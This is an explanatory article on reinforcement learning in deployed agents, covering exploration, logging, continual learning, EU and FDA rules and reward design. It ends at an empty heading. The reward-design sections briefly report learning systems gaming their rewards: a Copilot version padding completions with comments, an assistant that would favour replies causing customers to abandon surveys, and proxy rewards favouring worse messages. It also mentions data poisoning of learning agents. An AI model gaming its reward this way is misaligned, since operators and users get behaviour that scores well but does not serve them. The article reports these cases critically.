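# Reinforcement learning in deployed agents: choosing actions, exploring and updating the policy during operation

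## How an agent learns while it operates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Unlike a supervised learning program, which is given the correct answer to every training example, it receives only the scores of the actions it tried.

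Most reinforcement learning programs stop learning before anyone uses them. Developers train them in a simulator, through self-play or on past records, and then freeze the result. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern train-then-fix. Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Fewer systems keep learning from the people they serve. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that matches drivers with riders and learns from each match. The software company Cursor updates its coding models from its customers' reactions. Oralytics, a smartphone app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to look after their teeth, learned from its users throughout a clinical trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*.

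### The parts of the problem

For example, a help-desk assistant for a software product might have three ways to reply when a customer describes a problem: step-by-step instructions, a link to a support article, or a question back to the customer. Instructions solve the problem 30% of the time and the link 25%. The question solves it 10% of the time, when working out the answer leads the customer to the fault. The assistant doesn't know these rates at first and has to estimate them from the results of its replies.

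The assistant is the agent, and the environment is everything it interacts with but does not control, including customers. The state, s, is the information the agent has when it decides, such as the customer's message and the software version. The action, a, is the reply it sends. The reward, r, is the number assigned to the outcome, here 1 if the problem goes away and 0 otherwise. The policy, π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy that always sends instructions receives an average reward of 0.30 per customer, while one that picks among the three replies at random receives about 0.22. The difference is the random policy's regret, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action, and amounts to roughly eight more unsolved problems per hundred customers.

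Microsoft has run a real assistant much like this one. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version whose state includes the customer's query and operating system. The agent can show a solution at once, ask a yes/no question, offer several topics to choose from, or say that it has not understood. Its main reward comes from customers' survey answers about whether the solution worked.

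### One turn of the loop

The agent first observes the state, then draws an action from its policy. Suppose the help-desk policy currently assigns a probability of 0.8 to sending instructions and 0.1 to each of the other two replies, and this time the agent draws the link.

The system must then log the interaction, a step that is easy to neglect. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) built the Decision Service, a general system for such loops, which they describe in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. It stores the context, the action, the reward and the probability with which the policy chose that action. Engineers can later use the probability to estimate how a different policy would have performed. If only one customer in ten received the link, each of those records must represent ten customers in an estimate of what would have happened if everyone had received it, so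 the calculation divides the reward by 0.1. The system has to write the record at the moment of decision. On the MSN news site, which uses the service, editors sometimes lock a story in place over the algorithm's choice, and a log that pairs the editors' story with the algorithm's probability is wrong.

The reward often arrives late. A customer who is sent a link may need an hour to read the article and try the fix, while a customer who is given instructions may report success within a minute. An agent that learned only from the rewards received so far would underrate the link because its rewards take longer to arrive. Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by giving each decision a key, waiting a fixed time (ten minutes at MSN) for a reward with the same key, and entering a default value such as 0 if none appears.

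Last, the agent updates its estimates before the next customer writes in. If the link solved two of the first ten customers' problems and then solves the eleventh's, its estimated success rate rises from 20% to 27%, and the policy may become more likely to choose it.

Oralytics spread the same loop over a week. Each morning, the software collected data from participants' electric toothbrushes, matched the new rewards with earlier states and actions, and computed each person's probability of receiving a prompt before the morning and evening brushing. It then used a random draw with that probability to decide whether to send the prompt. On Sundays, the algorithm updated its policy using everyone's accumulated records. All participants shared one policy because the algorithm made only 140 decisions per person over 70 days, which gave it little data to learn from.

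### Why the agent has to experiment

When the assistant sends the link and the problem persists, it learns something about the link but nothing about the instructions, which might have worked for that customer. Supervised learning avoids this difficulty because a correct label shows how good every possible answer would have been. A simulator can also avoid it by running the same situation again with a different action. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) note in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, which discusses Microsoft's assistant, that a live system never observes how its users would have reacted to the replies they did not get.

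Suppose the assistant tries each reply once and from then on always sends the one with the best average so far. Instructions are the best reply, but they fail on their single trial 70% of the time. In about 23% of launches, they fail while at least one other reply succeeds. The average for instructions is then zero, while the average of any reply that has worked once stays above zero, so the assistant never sends instructions again. For as long as it runs, it solves at least five fewer problems per hundred customers than it would by sending instructions. More customers do not help, because they only add evidence about replies the assistant already sends.

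The agent has to divide its choices between exploitation, taking the action that now looks best, and exploration, taking an action partly to learn what it leads to. Methods for doing this range from occasionally choosing at random to favouring actions whose outcomes are uncertain. With any of these methods, a bad trial during operation can leave a customer with a broken program, whereas a bad trial in a simulator before release wastes computing time.

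### What old records are worth

Each update changes the policy, so the records already in the log come from earlier versions. Experience that the current version produced is on-policy data, and all other experience is off-policy.

The distinction matters most for policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and lower the probability of the others. In their basic form, these methods need data from the policy they are changing. This is one reason Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in short cycles. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained that frequent releases keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy. They thought older data would make training harder and raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

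Microsoft's team instead trained on logs from past as well as current policies, using the recorded action probabilities to correct for differences between the policies. If the old help-desk policy asked a question 10% of the time and the new one would ask it 40% of the time, each old record of a question counts four times. With this correction, a few heavily weighted records can dominate the estimate. Karampatziakis and colleagues give the example of a policy that chose among 20 actions and picked one at random a tenth of the time. For judging a new policy that agrees with it in half of all cases and otherwise acts at random, its log is only as informative as one about a hundredth of its size.

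### Single decisions and sequences

So far, each customer has been a separate problem. The agent sees a situation, picks one action and gets a reward, and its choice is assumed not to affect later situations. This setup is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Real conversations do not quite fit it, as Microsoft's engineers knew. They eventually wanted one agent to manage the whole conversation, but they began with single decisions because they judged that managing the whole conversation would take far more data and engineering.

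What they gave up becomes visible if the help-desk conversation is allowed to continue. Suppose that a customer who gets instructions or a link leaves afterwards, whatever the result. A customer who gets a question answers it, and the assistant's next reply, now better informed, solves half of the remaining problems. The question still has the lowest immediate reward, 0.10, yet it may be the best opening. Comparing it with the others requires a way to add up rewards over time:

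G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

G is the return, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0.9, the question is worth 0.10 + 0.9 × (0.90 × 0.50), or about 0.51, compared with 0.30 for instructions. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so instructions are again worth more.

These expected returns are called values, and a value function estimates them for a state, V(s), or for an action taken in a state, Q(s,a). The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), the difference between its value and the average for that state under the current policy. If the assistant opened half its conversations with instructions and half with a question, the state's value would be about 0.40 and the question would have an advantage of about 0.10.

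The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five elements: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the probabilities P of moving to each next state given the present state and action, the reward function R and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. Lyft's problem has this sequential form because assigning a driver to a rider moves the driver across town and changes which matches are possible next. Oralytics used a type of bandit algorithm, but its designers built into the reward an approximation of each prompt's effect on later states, so that a prompt that wore out a participant's patience would score lower.

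Behdin and colleagues object that the model suits deployed systems poorly because it assumes that P and R stay the same and that the agent can return to earlier states. Neither assumption usually holds once real users are involved. They prefer to describe an agent by its learning rule, a function that maps everything that has happened so far to the agent's next policy. Train-then-fix is the special case in which the rule eventually stops producing new policies. Rules that never stop differ in practice in how often the agent changes and which part of it changes.

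### Three speeds of learning

The fastest agents update after every step. This is called streaming, and *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as learning from each new transition immediately, without replaying stored experience or averaging over small batches. The field's early algorithms worked this way, but *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) recounts that the field moved away from streaming when neural networks replaced tables of values and researchers adopted the batch methods of deep learning. The help-desk assistant could easily update its three averages after each customer. In a neural network, however, one update changes the output for many states at once, and a single odd experience can do damage that a batch would have averaged away. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*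 (2024) therefore requires every update to be stable, and its method pursues this partly by limiting the size of updates. Streaming agents have since learned from scratch to reach with a robot arm and to steer a Roomba, though walking on four legs remains much harder to learn this way.

Most of the documented commercial systems update in batches. The policy stays fixed for some hours or days while records accumulate, then changes. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, completes a cycle in one and a half to two hours. Composer takes about five hours, during which Cursor collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and tests the result before release. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is so noisy that large batches would be needed anyway. A system can also learn from each record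 as it arrives but release updates at intervals. The learner at MSN processed records one by one, but the site received a new model only every five minutes.

Sajeev and colleagues compared batch updating with a fixed policy. For two weeks, they retrained part of their support model every hour on new traffic, while a control group of customers used a frozen version. The share of surveyed sessions in which the customer's problem was solved rose by 1.48% relative to the control, and the other measures hardly changed. The updating version also explored more, so the gain cannot be attributed to the updates alone.

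An agent can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. This third route is common with language models, because their output depends on their input text as well as their weights. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), the agent retrieves a relevant skill from an external memory, acts on it, and rewrites the memory based on the result. The policy changes even though the model does not, because the same request can now lead to a different action. A lesson can take effect on the next task without a training run. However, old and new experience must share the limited space in the model's input, and reading the memory takes computation every time.

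Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested an agent on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, each run four times. After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule into memory. When it received only a verdict of success or failure, which is an ordinary reward, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it was also shown the correct actions after a failure, the ratio was 2.6. That condition is closer to supervised learning, because the correction removes the need to find the right action by trial and error. Both figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the tasks repeated, the verdicts were always accurate, and the authors' company makes the memory system.

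Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They scored a small language model on each of 109 tasks before it could learn anything from that task, so only lessons from earlier, related tasks could help. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without adaptation, 49.4% when it kept past attempts in its context, and 51.6% when a policy-gradient method also updated its weights. With past attempts in context, the agent looked things up less, but it also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its own answer. The weight updates raised the success rate only slightly, but they helped restore those checks.

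## Deciding whether a deployed agent should keep learning

An agent's operator can freeze its policy at release, retrain it from time to time, or use continual learning. Retraining replaces one fixed policy with another, on a schedule or when performance falls too low. In continual learning, a learning rule keeps changing the policy for as long as the agent runs.

In practice these options overlap. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a learning rule, but they distinguish it from continual learning because engineers decide when to retrain, whereas a continual learner updates on its own. Cursor's cycles of a few hours fall in between. If an agent writes lessons into a memory, freezing its policy means freezing the memory too.

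### Problems in which learning should never stop

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines a reinforcement learning problem as continual if "the best agents never stop learning". The formal definition starts from a set of fixed policies, called a basis. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights is one member of the basis. A learning rule picks a member after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always acts as one particular member would. The problem is continual if none of the highest-scoring agents ever stops learning, which implies that no member of the basis is the best possible agent.

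The answer therefore depends on which policies the designer allows. Suppose that office workers write to the help desk on weekdays, when instructions solve 40% of problems and the link solves 20%, and that home users write in at weekends, when the two rates are reversed. If the state does not include the day, the best fixed policy always sends instructions and solves about 34% of problems. An agent that switches replies every Saturday and Monday does better, but it can never stop switching. If the state includes the day, one fixed policy solves 40% all week and there is nothing left to learn. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from a degenerate case, any continual problem is no longer continual under some other basis. They argue that the definition is still meaningful because computing power and memory limit the policies a designer can really use. Operators would therefore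 do well to check first whether adding a missing fact to the state would let a fixed policy handle the changes, though this works only for changes somebody foresaw.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small grid world that switches at random among ten versions, about once every thousand steps. Each version has its own walls and rewards, and the agent cannot see which one is active. They tested two forms of Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of Q(s,a) for every action in every state and moves it part of the way towards each new result. The fraction it moves is the step size. One form kept the step size at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the form with the constant step size earned a higher average reward. This is unsurprising, as Abel and colleagues say, because they built the world so that no fixed policy could remain the best.

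When nothing changes, the same constant step size causes lasting errors. If the help-desk assistant uses a step size of 0.1 to track a reply that works 30% of the time, its estimate never settles, because it keeps reacting to noise in recent results. The standard deviation stays at about 10 percentage points, twice the gap between instructions and the link. The assistant would keep putting the link first by mistake for as long as it ran, whereas a plain average of all results would eventually get the order right.

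### The case for learning after release

Behdin and colleagues argue that many real deployments resemble the switching grid world more than a stable one. They use the term "measurable deployment" for cases where the agent cannot reach an optimal policy with the capacity, data and time it has, but continues to receive a reliable reward. They hold that freezing the policy in these cases gives up performance.

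They identify four sources of non-stationarity, or change over time that makes earlier learning outdated. The agent's own actions can change its environment, as when a recommendation system shapes its users' tastes. The environment can also change for outside reasons, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or market shifts. Goals can change when the people responsible for the system revise their priorities or a regulator adds a constraint. The agent can also meet situations that its training never included, including rare disasters that it wrongly treated as impossible.

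Of these sources of change, gradual drift in the environment is the strongest case for continual learning, because ordinary feedback reveals it and small updates can keep up with it. When people change the agent's goal, they must rewrite the reward anyway, so they can retrain the agent at the same time. A rare disaster provides only one example to learn from, and only after the harm is done. When the agent itself causes the change, updating may keep up with the change or make it worse. For example, a recommendation system that has narrowed its users' tastes could narrow them further by learning from them.

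Behdin and colleagues give checkers as an example of a game where further learning has no purpose. Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved the game in 2007, so more experience can't improve their program's win rate. Many famous systems also competed with fixed policies, although their games were unsolved. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and then played people without learning further. OpenAI Five did the same in the video game Dota 2, and GT Sophy in the racing game Gran Turismo. Behdin and colleagues attribute these successes to environments that were stable or easy to simulate, or to deployments too short for much to change. The successes show that a fixed policy works when the rules don't change, but they are little guide to whether an agent that has to serve customers for years should keep learning.

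Behdin and colleagues built a simulation called Rusting Pendulum, in which an agent applies torque to a hinged rod to swing it upright and keep it there while rust increases the joint's friction over 250,000 steps. One agent updated its policy throughout, and every 30,000 steps the researchers saved a copy of that policy and ran the copy without further updates. Without rust, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. With rust, the copies failed as friction built up because they had never learned the larger torques that the stiffer joint required, while the agent that kept learning stayed near the best possible performance. These results held across 30 runs.

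The experiment isolates the effect of drift, but its simulator meets every condition the argument requires. It computes an exact reward at every step, and a bad action only lowers the score. On a real machine, the sensor that measures the angle might rust too. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a failing sensor can corrupt whatever the agent learns from it. They also note that many instruments can score a robot vacuum cleaner in the factory, but it gets only sporadic feedback in a home. They restrict their position to cases where the reward exists and can be trusted. Their examples of reliable feedback are click-through rates, revenue and the share of suggestions that users accept. All three are easy to collect, but that does not make them trustworthy measures of what the operator wants.

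They reduce the practitioner's decision to three questions. Does the system still receive a reward signal after release? Does its performance decline if nobody intervenes? Is periodic retraining costly, slow or insufficient? If all three answers are yes, they conclude that a fixed policy is losing performance. The last question rules out more systems than it may seem to, because many agents decline slowly enough for yearly retraining to keep up. The list leaves out the harm a bad update could do before anyone noticed it.

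### What freezing makes possible

An agent's performance depends on its policy and on the world in which it acts. Engineers can run a frozen policy on ten thousand test cases before release, and the same policy will still be making decisions a year later. Customers may by then bring cases unlike those in the tests, but the operator knows that any change in performance comes from a change in the world. If the agent keeps learning, its policy can change at the same time as the world, and by Friday it may no longer be running the policy that engineers tested on Monday. Periodic retraining keeps much of the benefit of freezing because each version stays fixed long enough to be tested, but the agent adapts later than it would if it learned continuously.

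Behdin and colleagues reply to this objection that fixed policies are not a viable safer alternative. Because the world changes, they argue, a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which brings its own risks. Their example is an industrial robot arm that repeats one task. The task looks stationary, but the arm becomes less accurate as its joints wear. They add that the large literature on safe reinforcement learning reflects a need to adapt to stay safe.

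The first part of the reply is right, and it shows that a policy is not safe merely because it once passed its tests. But it does not show that a learning agent would be safer. That would require comparing how often, and how badly, each kind of agent causes harm under the same drift. Rusting Pendulum compares rewards, in an environment where nothing can break. The existence of a literature on safe learning does not settle the matter either, since researchers also write about problems they have not solved. Behdin and colleagues describe the aim as making "adaptation safer than stagnation", but they also tell operators to monitor safety constraints and keep a fallback policy ready. The need for a fallback suggests that engineers have not yet reached that aim.

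*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) studies agents that must both adapt and obey safety constraints. It treats as an open question whether an agent will still obey a constraint after adapting to new conditions. Methods designed to keep an agent safe may suffer from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new experience. The paper proposes two candidate algorithms and concludes that current methods are inadequate. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, describes research on continual reinforcement learning as still young. It says that no single algorithm is likely to perform well in every environment and that results depend heavily on settings the designer has to choose. An operator therefore cannot assume that a standard method's safety record will carry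 over to a new environment.

A faulty reward also changes the behaviour of a learning agent, but not that of a frozen one. Suppose a software error marks every unanswered help-desk survey as a success. A frozen assistant keeps sending the same replies, so only the operator's statistics are wrong, but a learning assistant starts to favour replies that make customers give up without answering the survey. The feedback that lets an agent adapt to changing conditions also exposes it to errors and deliberate manipulation.

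Behdin and colleagues suggest that a learning agent could also adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch. This seems to me the weakest part of their case.

A learning agent adapts only to what its reward measures, so someone must add a new rule to the reward before the agent can learn it. The agent then learns to obey the rule by breaking it and receiving a low reward, but a legal prohibition normally has to hold from the first day. A fixed filter that blocks the forbidden action enforces the rule immediately, whether or not the agent keeps learning.

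Whether a deployed agent should keep learning varies by system. The case for learning is stronger when conditions drift quickly, because a frozen policy becomes outdated sooner, and weaker when a single bad update could do serious harm.

### What the law allows

In some fields, the law also limits the operator's choice. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's overview *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The Act allows such systems to keep learning after release under certain conditions.

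Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, developers of a high-risk system that continues to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Credit scoring shows how such a feedback loop can arise. A lender sees repayments only from people to whom it lent money. If the system wrongly rejects applicants from one district, the lender gets no repayment records that could reveal the mistake, and each update trains on data that leaves those applicants out. The same article requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. It also calls for measures against data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data. An agent that learns from its users is exposed to this because its training data includes whatever they send.

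The other condition concerns the conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must complete it before the system goes on the market and repeat it after any substantial modification. Continual learning would be impossible in practice if every learned update counted as a substantial modification, but the European Commission's text of *Article 43* exempts changes to a learning system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

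No provider can list in advance the exact policies that an agent will learn, since the agent would then have nothing to learn. The workable reading is that the provider sets limits on how the policy can change. For the help-desk assistant, the documentation could name the three permitted replies, set a minimum and maximum probability for each, and state a success rate below which learning stops. Such limits are much harder to write for a neural network, in which one update can alter the response to any input, so the exemption favours agents that learn within a small, describable space.

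These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, and the new dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready. The amendment replaced only the third paragraph of Article 43, so the exemption for learning systems in the fourth paragraph is unchanged.

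A system put on the market before the high-risk rules take effect is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator who releases a learning agent early therefore has to consider whether its updates could add up to a significant design change.

Responsibility can also move to a customer. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification turns an existing system into a high-risk one may become its new provider, with a provider's duties. This could happen to a firm that buys a general assistant and adapts it to rank job applicants. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then share documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

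The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that staff make. As in Europe, the manufacturer has to know beforehand what kind of change it wants and what result would count as a failure, so a plan to let the device learn whatever raises its reward would not be enough.

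Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, so it excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats safety assurance for "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, as a different problem from assurance for "learning" systems, which change in service. The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Omnibus requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future aviation rules for AI safety components. These include the requirement on feedback loops, so the drafters will have to consider systems that learn, but this obligation does not itself authorise their use in aircraft.

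### Two decisions

For example, an employer might receive 2,000 applications a year, rank them with software, and hire 20 people. The natural reward for the software is whether each new employee is doing well after a year, so it gets only 20 rewards a year, each a year after the hire. If 14 of the 20 do well, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 85%, which is far too wide a range to guide an update. The other 1,980 applicants produce no reward, so the software could learn that it had underrated some of them only if the employer hired people it had ranked low.

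Performance may well decline as jobs change, but this will take years, so retraining can keep pace. The case for continued learning fails on the first of the three questions because of the reward, and on the third because jobs change slowly. Learning would also create the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 addresses, and would harm people who never find out why they were rejected. The employer should freeze the software, audit its rankings every year, and replace it with a newly tested version when the audit shows a need. Once the high-risk rules apply to recruitment, a substantially modified version will need a new conformity assessment, which the provider can carry out internally for this use.

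The help-desk assistant is a better candidate for learning. Suppose it serves 1,000 customers a day, and a redesign of the software cuts the success rate of instructions from 30% to 15%, while the link still solves 25% of problems. If the assistant is retrained monthly, it will keep sending instructions for about 15 days on average after the redesign, leaving about 1,500 problems unsolved that the link would have solved. Retraining on the day of the redesign would not help, because the records would still describe the old software.

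A learning assistant could keep its estimate current by always sending the link to 5% of customers. In normal periods, this would mean about 2.5 fewer solved problems a day. After the redesign, the assistant would detect the fall within about a day from the results of the other 950 customers, with roughly 100 problems left unsolved. Learning therefore prevents around 1,400 unsolved problems per redesign, but the trials cancel that gain after 560 days. The assistant should keep learning if changes of this size come more often than about every eighteen months; otherwise, monthly retraining is better.

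The updates can run overnight, so staff have time to check each version before customers use it. Staff can also test all three replies before release and remove any that might damage a customer's program. After that, the assistant learns only how to choose among replies that passed those tests, so an out-of-date evaluation of its policy matters much less than it would for an agent that can invent new actions.

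## Turning live feedback into a reward

A deployed agent cannot directly observe whether it helped someone. It gets signals such as a key press, a completed ride or 95 seconds of toothbrushing, which its designers have to turn into numbers. The agent then learns to do whatever scores well, which may not be what the designers intended. If a ride-matching system gets a reward of 1 for every completed ride, it will learn to favour short trips, because a driver can complete more of them in an hour. If the reward is the fare instead, the system may favour long trips and keep people waiting when they only want to go a few streets.

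### Rewarding an accepted suggestion

Cursor Tab has to decide, as a programmer types, whether to show a suggestion or nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with three numbers: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

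0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing nothing always earns 0, so an agent that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40%, a suggestion earns 0.15 on average, and at 10% it loses 0.15.

The same construction works for any threshold t. The designer sets the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, which makes the expected reward p − t. Only the ratio between the two numbers affects the threshold, so rewards of 3 and −1 would also give 25%. The penalty for rejection is essential because, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for everything else, the agent would lose nothing by making a bad suggestion and would learn to make suggestions at every opportunity. The reward for showing nothing also affects the threshold. With rewards of 0.75 and −0.25, changing it from 0 to −0.10 would lower the threshold from 25% to 15%.

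After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the entire drop was in suggestions they rejected.

The 25% is an illustration, and a designer still needs a reason for choosing a threshold. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive one from the programmer's time. Every suggestion costs time to check, and sometimes time spent waiting for it to appear. An accepted suggestion saves the difference between writing the code by hand and editing the suggestion. Showing it pays off when p is above

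(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

If a suggestion takes 3 seconds to check and 8 to edit, and the code would take 20 seconds to write by hand, the threshold with no wait is 3/12, or 25%. For a longer piece of code that takes 4 seconds to check, 20 to edit and 60 to write, it is 10%. Using a single threshold for all suggestions is therefore a simplification, but it is hard to avoid because checking time is hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they predicted acceptance instead.

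Counting acceptances also favours short fragments over complete suggestions. Suppose a programmer would accept a ten-line suggestion 40% of the time, but would accept each line 90% of the time if offered separately. Under the three-number reward, the whole suggestion has an expected reward of 0.15, while the ten separate lines have a total expected reward of 6.5. Mozannar and colleagues looked for this bias by training a model to predict acceptance from records of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. They used the model to rank shortened versions of the correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the program contained at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked version for over 60 problems ended within the first fifth of the full solution. Copilot's own suggestions may have been short, which could explain part of the result.

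GitHub reached a similar conclusion from its experience with Copilot. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. It then began to count the accepted characters that stay in the code as well. An early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its completions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Cursor's production reward also takes a suggestion's size into account.

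### Charging now for a later cost

A prompt to brush one's teeth can improve tonight's brushing and still do harm, because people who get too many prompts start to ignore them. The Oralytics algorithm learns only from the brushing session that follows each decision, so it would miss this harm. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, deal with the problem by subtracting an estimate of the later cost from the immediate reward:

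R = Q − C, where Q = min(B − P, 180)

Q is brushing quality. B is the number of seconds the person brushed, and P is the number of seconds in which they pressed too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap of 180 removes any gain from over-brushing. C is the cost of a prompt. It is 0 if the algorithm sends nothing, and otherwise it is the sum of two penalties:

- ξ₁, if the person's recent brushing quality averages more than 111 seconds and they received prompts at more than about 50% of recent decision times;
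- ξ₂, if they received prompts at more than about 80% of recent decision times, however well they brush.

Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. The 2022 design set ξ₁ and ξ₂ at 100 each, subject to revision before the trial. If a person averages 120 seconds of brushing and has received prompts at 60% of recent decision times, another prompt incurs a penalty of 100, so it is worth sending only if it is expected to add more than 100 seconds of brushing. At 85%, both penalties apply, and their total of 200 exceeds the maximum reward for a session. Someone who averages 60 seconds and gets prompts 60% of the time incurs no penalty, because the designers expected good brushers to lose patience sooner.

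The penalty C is a rough estimate, fixed in advance, of how much sending a prompt reduces future value. In a Markov decision process, sending a prompt is right if its immediate gain exceeds that reduction, which is the expected value of the next state without the prompt minus the expected value with it. A more ambitious algorithm would learn this difference, while a bandit algorithm treats it as zero. Including C lets a bandit algorithm roughly account for the difference without having to learn anything extra from its scarce data.

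Trella and colleagues tested the idea on simulated participants who became less responsive after too many prompts. They judged each version by Q, the outcome they cared about, rather than by the penalised reward. The version with no penalty did worst in every environment. However, the simulated participants lost interest at exactly the thresholds written into the penalty. The result therefore shows that the penalty helps if people tire as the designers assumed, but the simulation could not test whether real people do.

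### Rewards that arrive late

Composer's users usually react to an edit within an hour, according to Jackson and colleagues, who expect the delay to grow as agents take on longer tasks. But each reaction should then be more informative, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

A fixed waiting period, as in the Decision Service, gives rewards time to arrive but means the agent learns from older data. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) found in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that even a five-minute delay in updating Twitter's advertising model could be very damaging. Instead of waiting, Twitter recorded every advert as a failure as soon as it appeared, then added a success record if the user clicked.

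Recording each advert as a failure immediately, then adding a success if one occurs, keeps the model current but makes its estimates too low, because every success is also counted as a failure. If the true success rate is p, each advert produces one failure and, on average, p successes, so the measured rate is p/(1 + p). A true rate of 30% looks like 23%, and an agent that acts only above 25% would wrongly stay silent. The designer can recover the true rate by dividing the measured rate by one minus that rate, or can weight the records to cancel the false failures. In live tests by Ktena and colleagues, correcting for false failures raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% compared with the uncorrected method.

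Until a customer reports success, the system cannot tell whether the report is delayed or will never come. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) shows that this problem is manageable if the distribution of delays is known. Suppose half of the customers who solve their problem with a link report it within an hour. If 100 customers receive a link and 12 report success within an hour, the best estimate of the final number of successes is 24. Customers who receive instructions report sooner, so their count needs a different correction.

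When an outcome takes weeks to appear, designers often reward an early sign of it instead. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, examined such a reward at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where an agent chose among about five versions of a phone notification. The company wanted purchases or similar conversions within 30 days, but the agent learned from a same-day signal. The signal and conversions rose together across users but moved in opposite directions across messages, with a rank correlation of about −0.8, so the agent was learning to prefer the messages that converted worst.

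Both patterns can hold at once. Keen customers open more notifications and buy more, whichever message they get, but a teasing headline may attract more opens and fewer purchases than a plain one. Because the agent chooses only the message, its designers can learn whether the reward favours messages that lead to more purchases only by comparing messages. The figure of −0.8 is very uncertain because it comes from five messages, and Lee and colleagues present the case as an anecdote. In a simulation where they knew the truth, a reward with the same defect produced results 50% worse than choosing at random.

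Waiting for the real outcome slows learning. In another simulation, the agent learned nothing for the length of the delay, and with a 14-day delay it had not settled on a good policy after 60 days. More traffic makes the eventual estimates more precise but doesn't shorten the wait for a 30-day outcome.

### Rewards that never arrive

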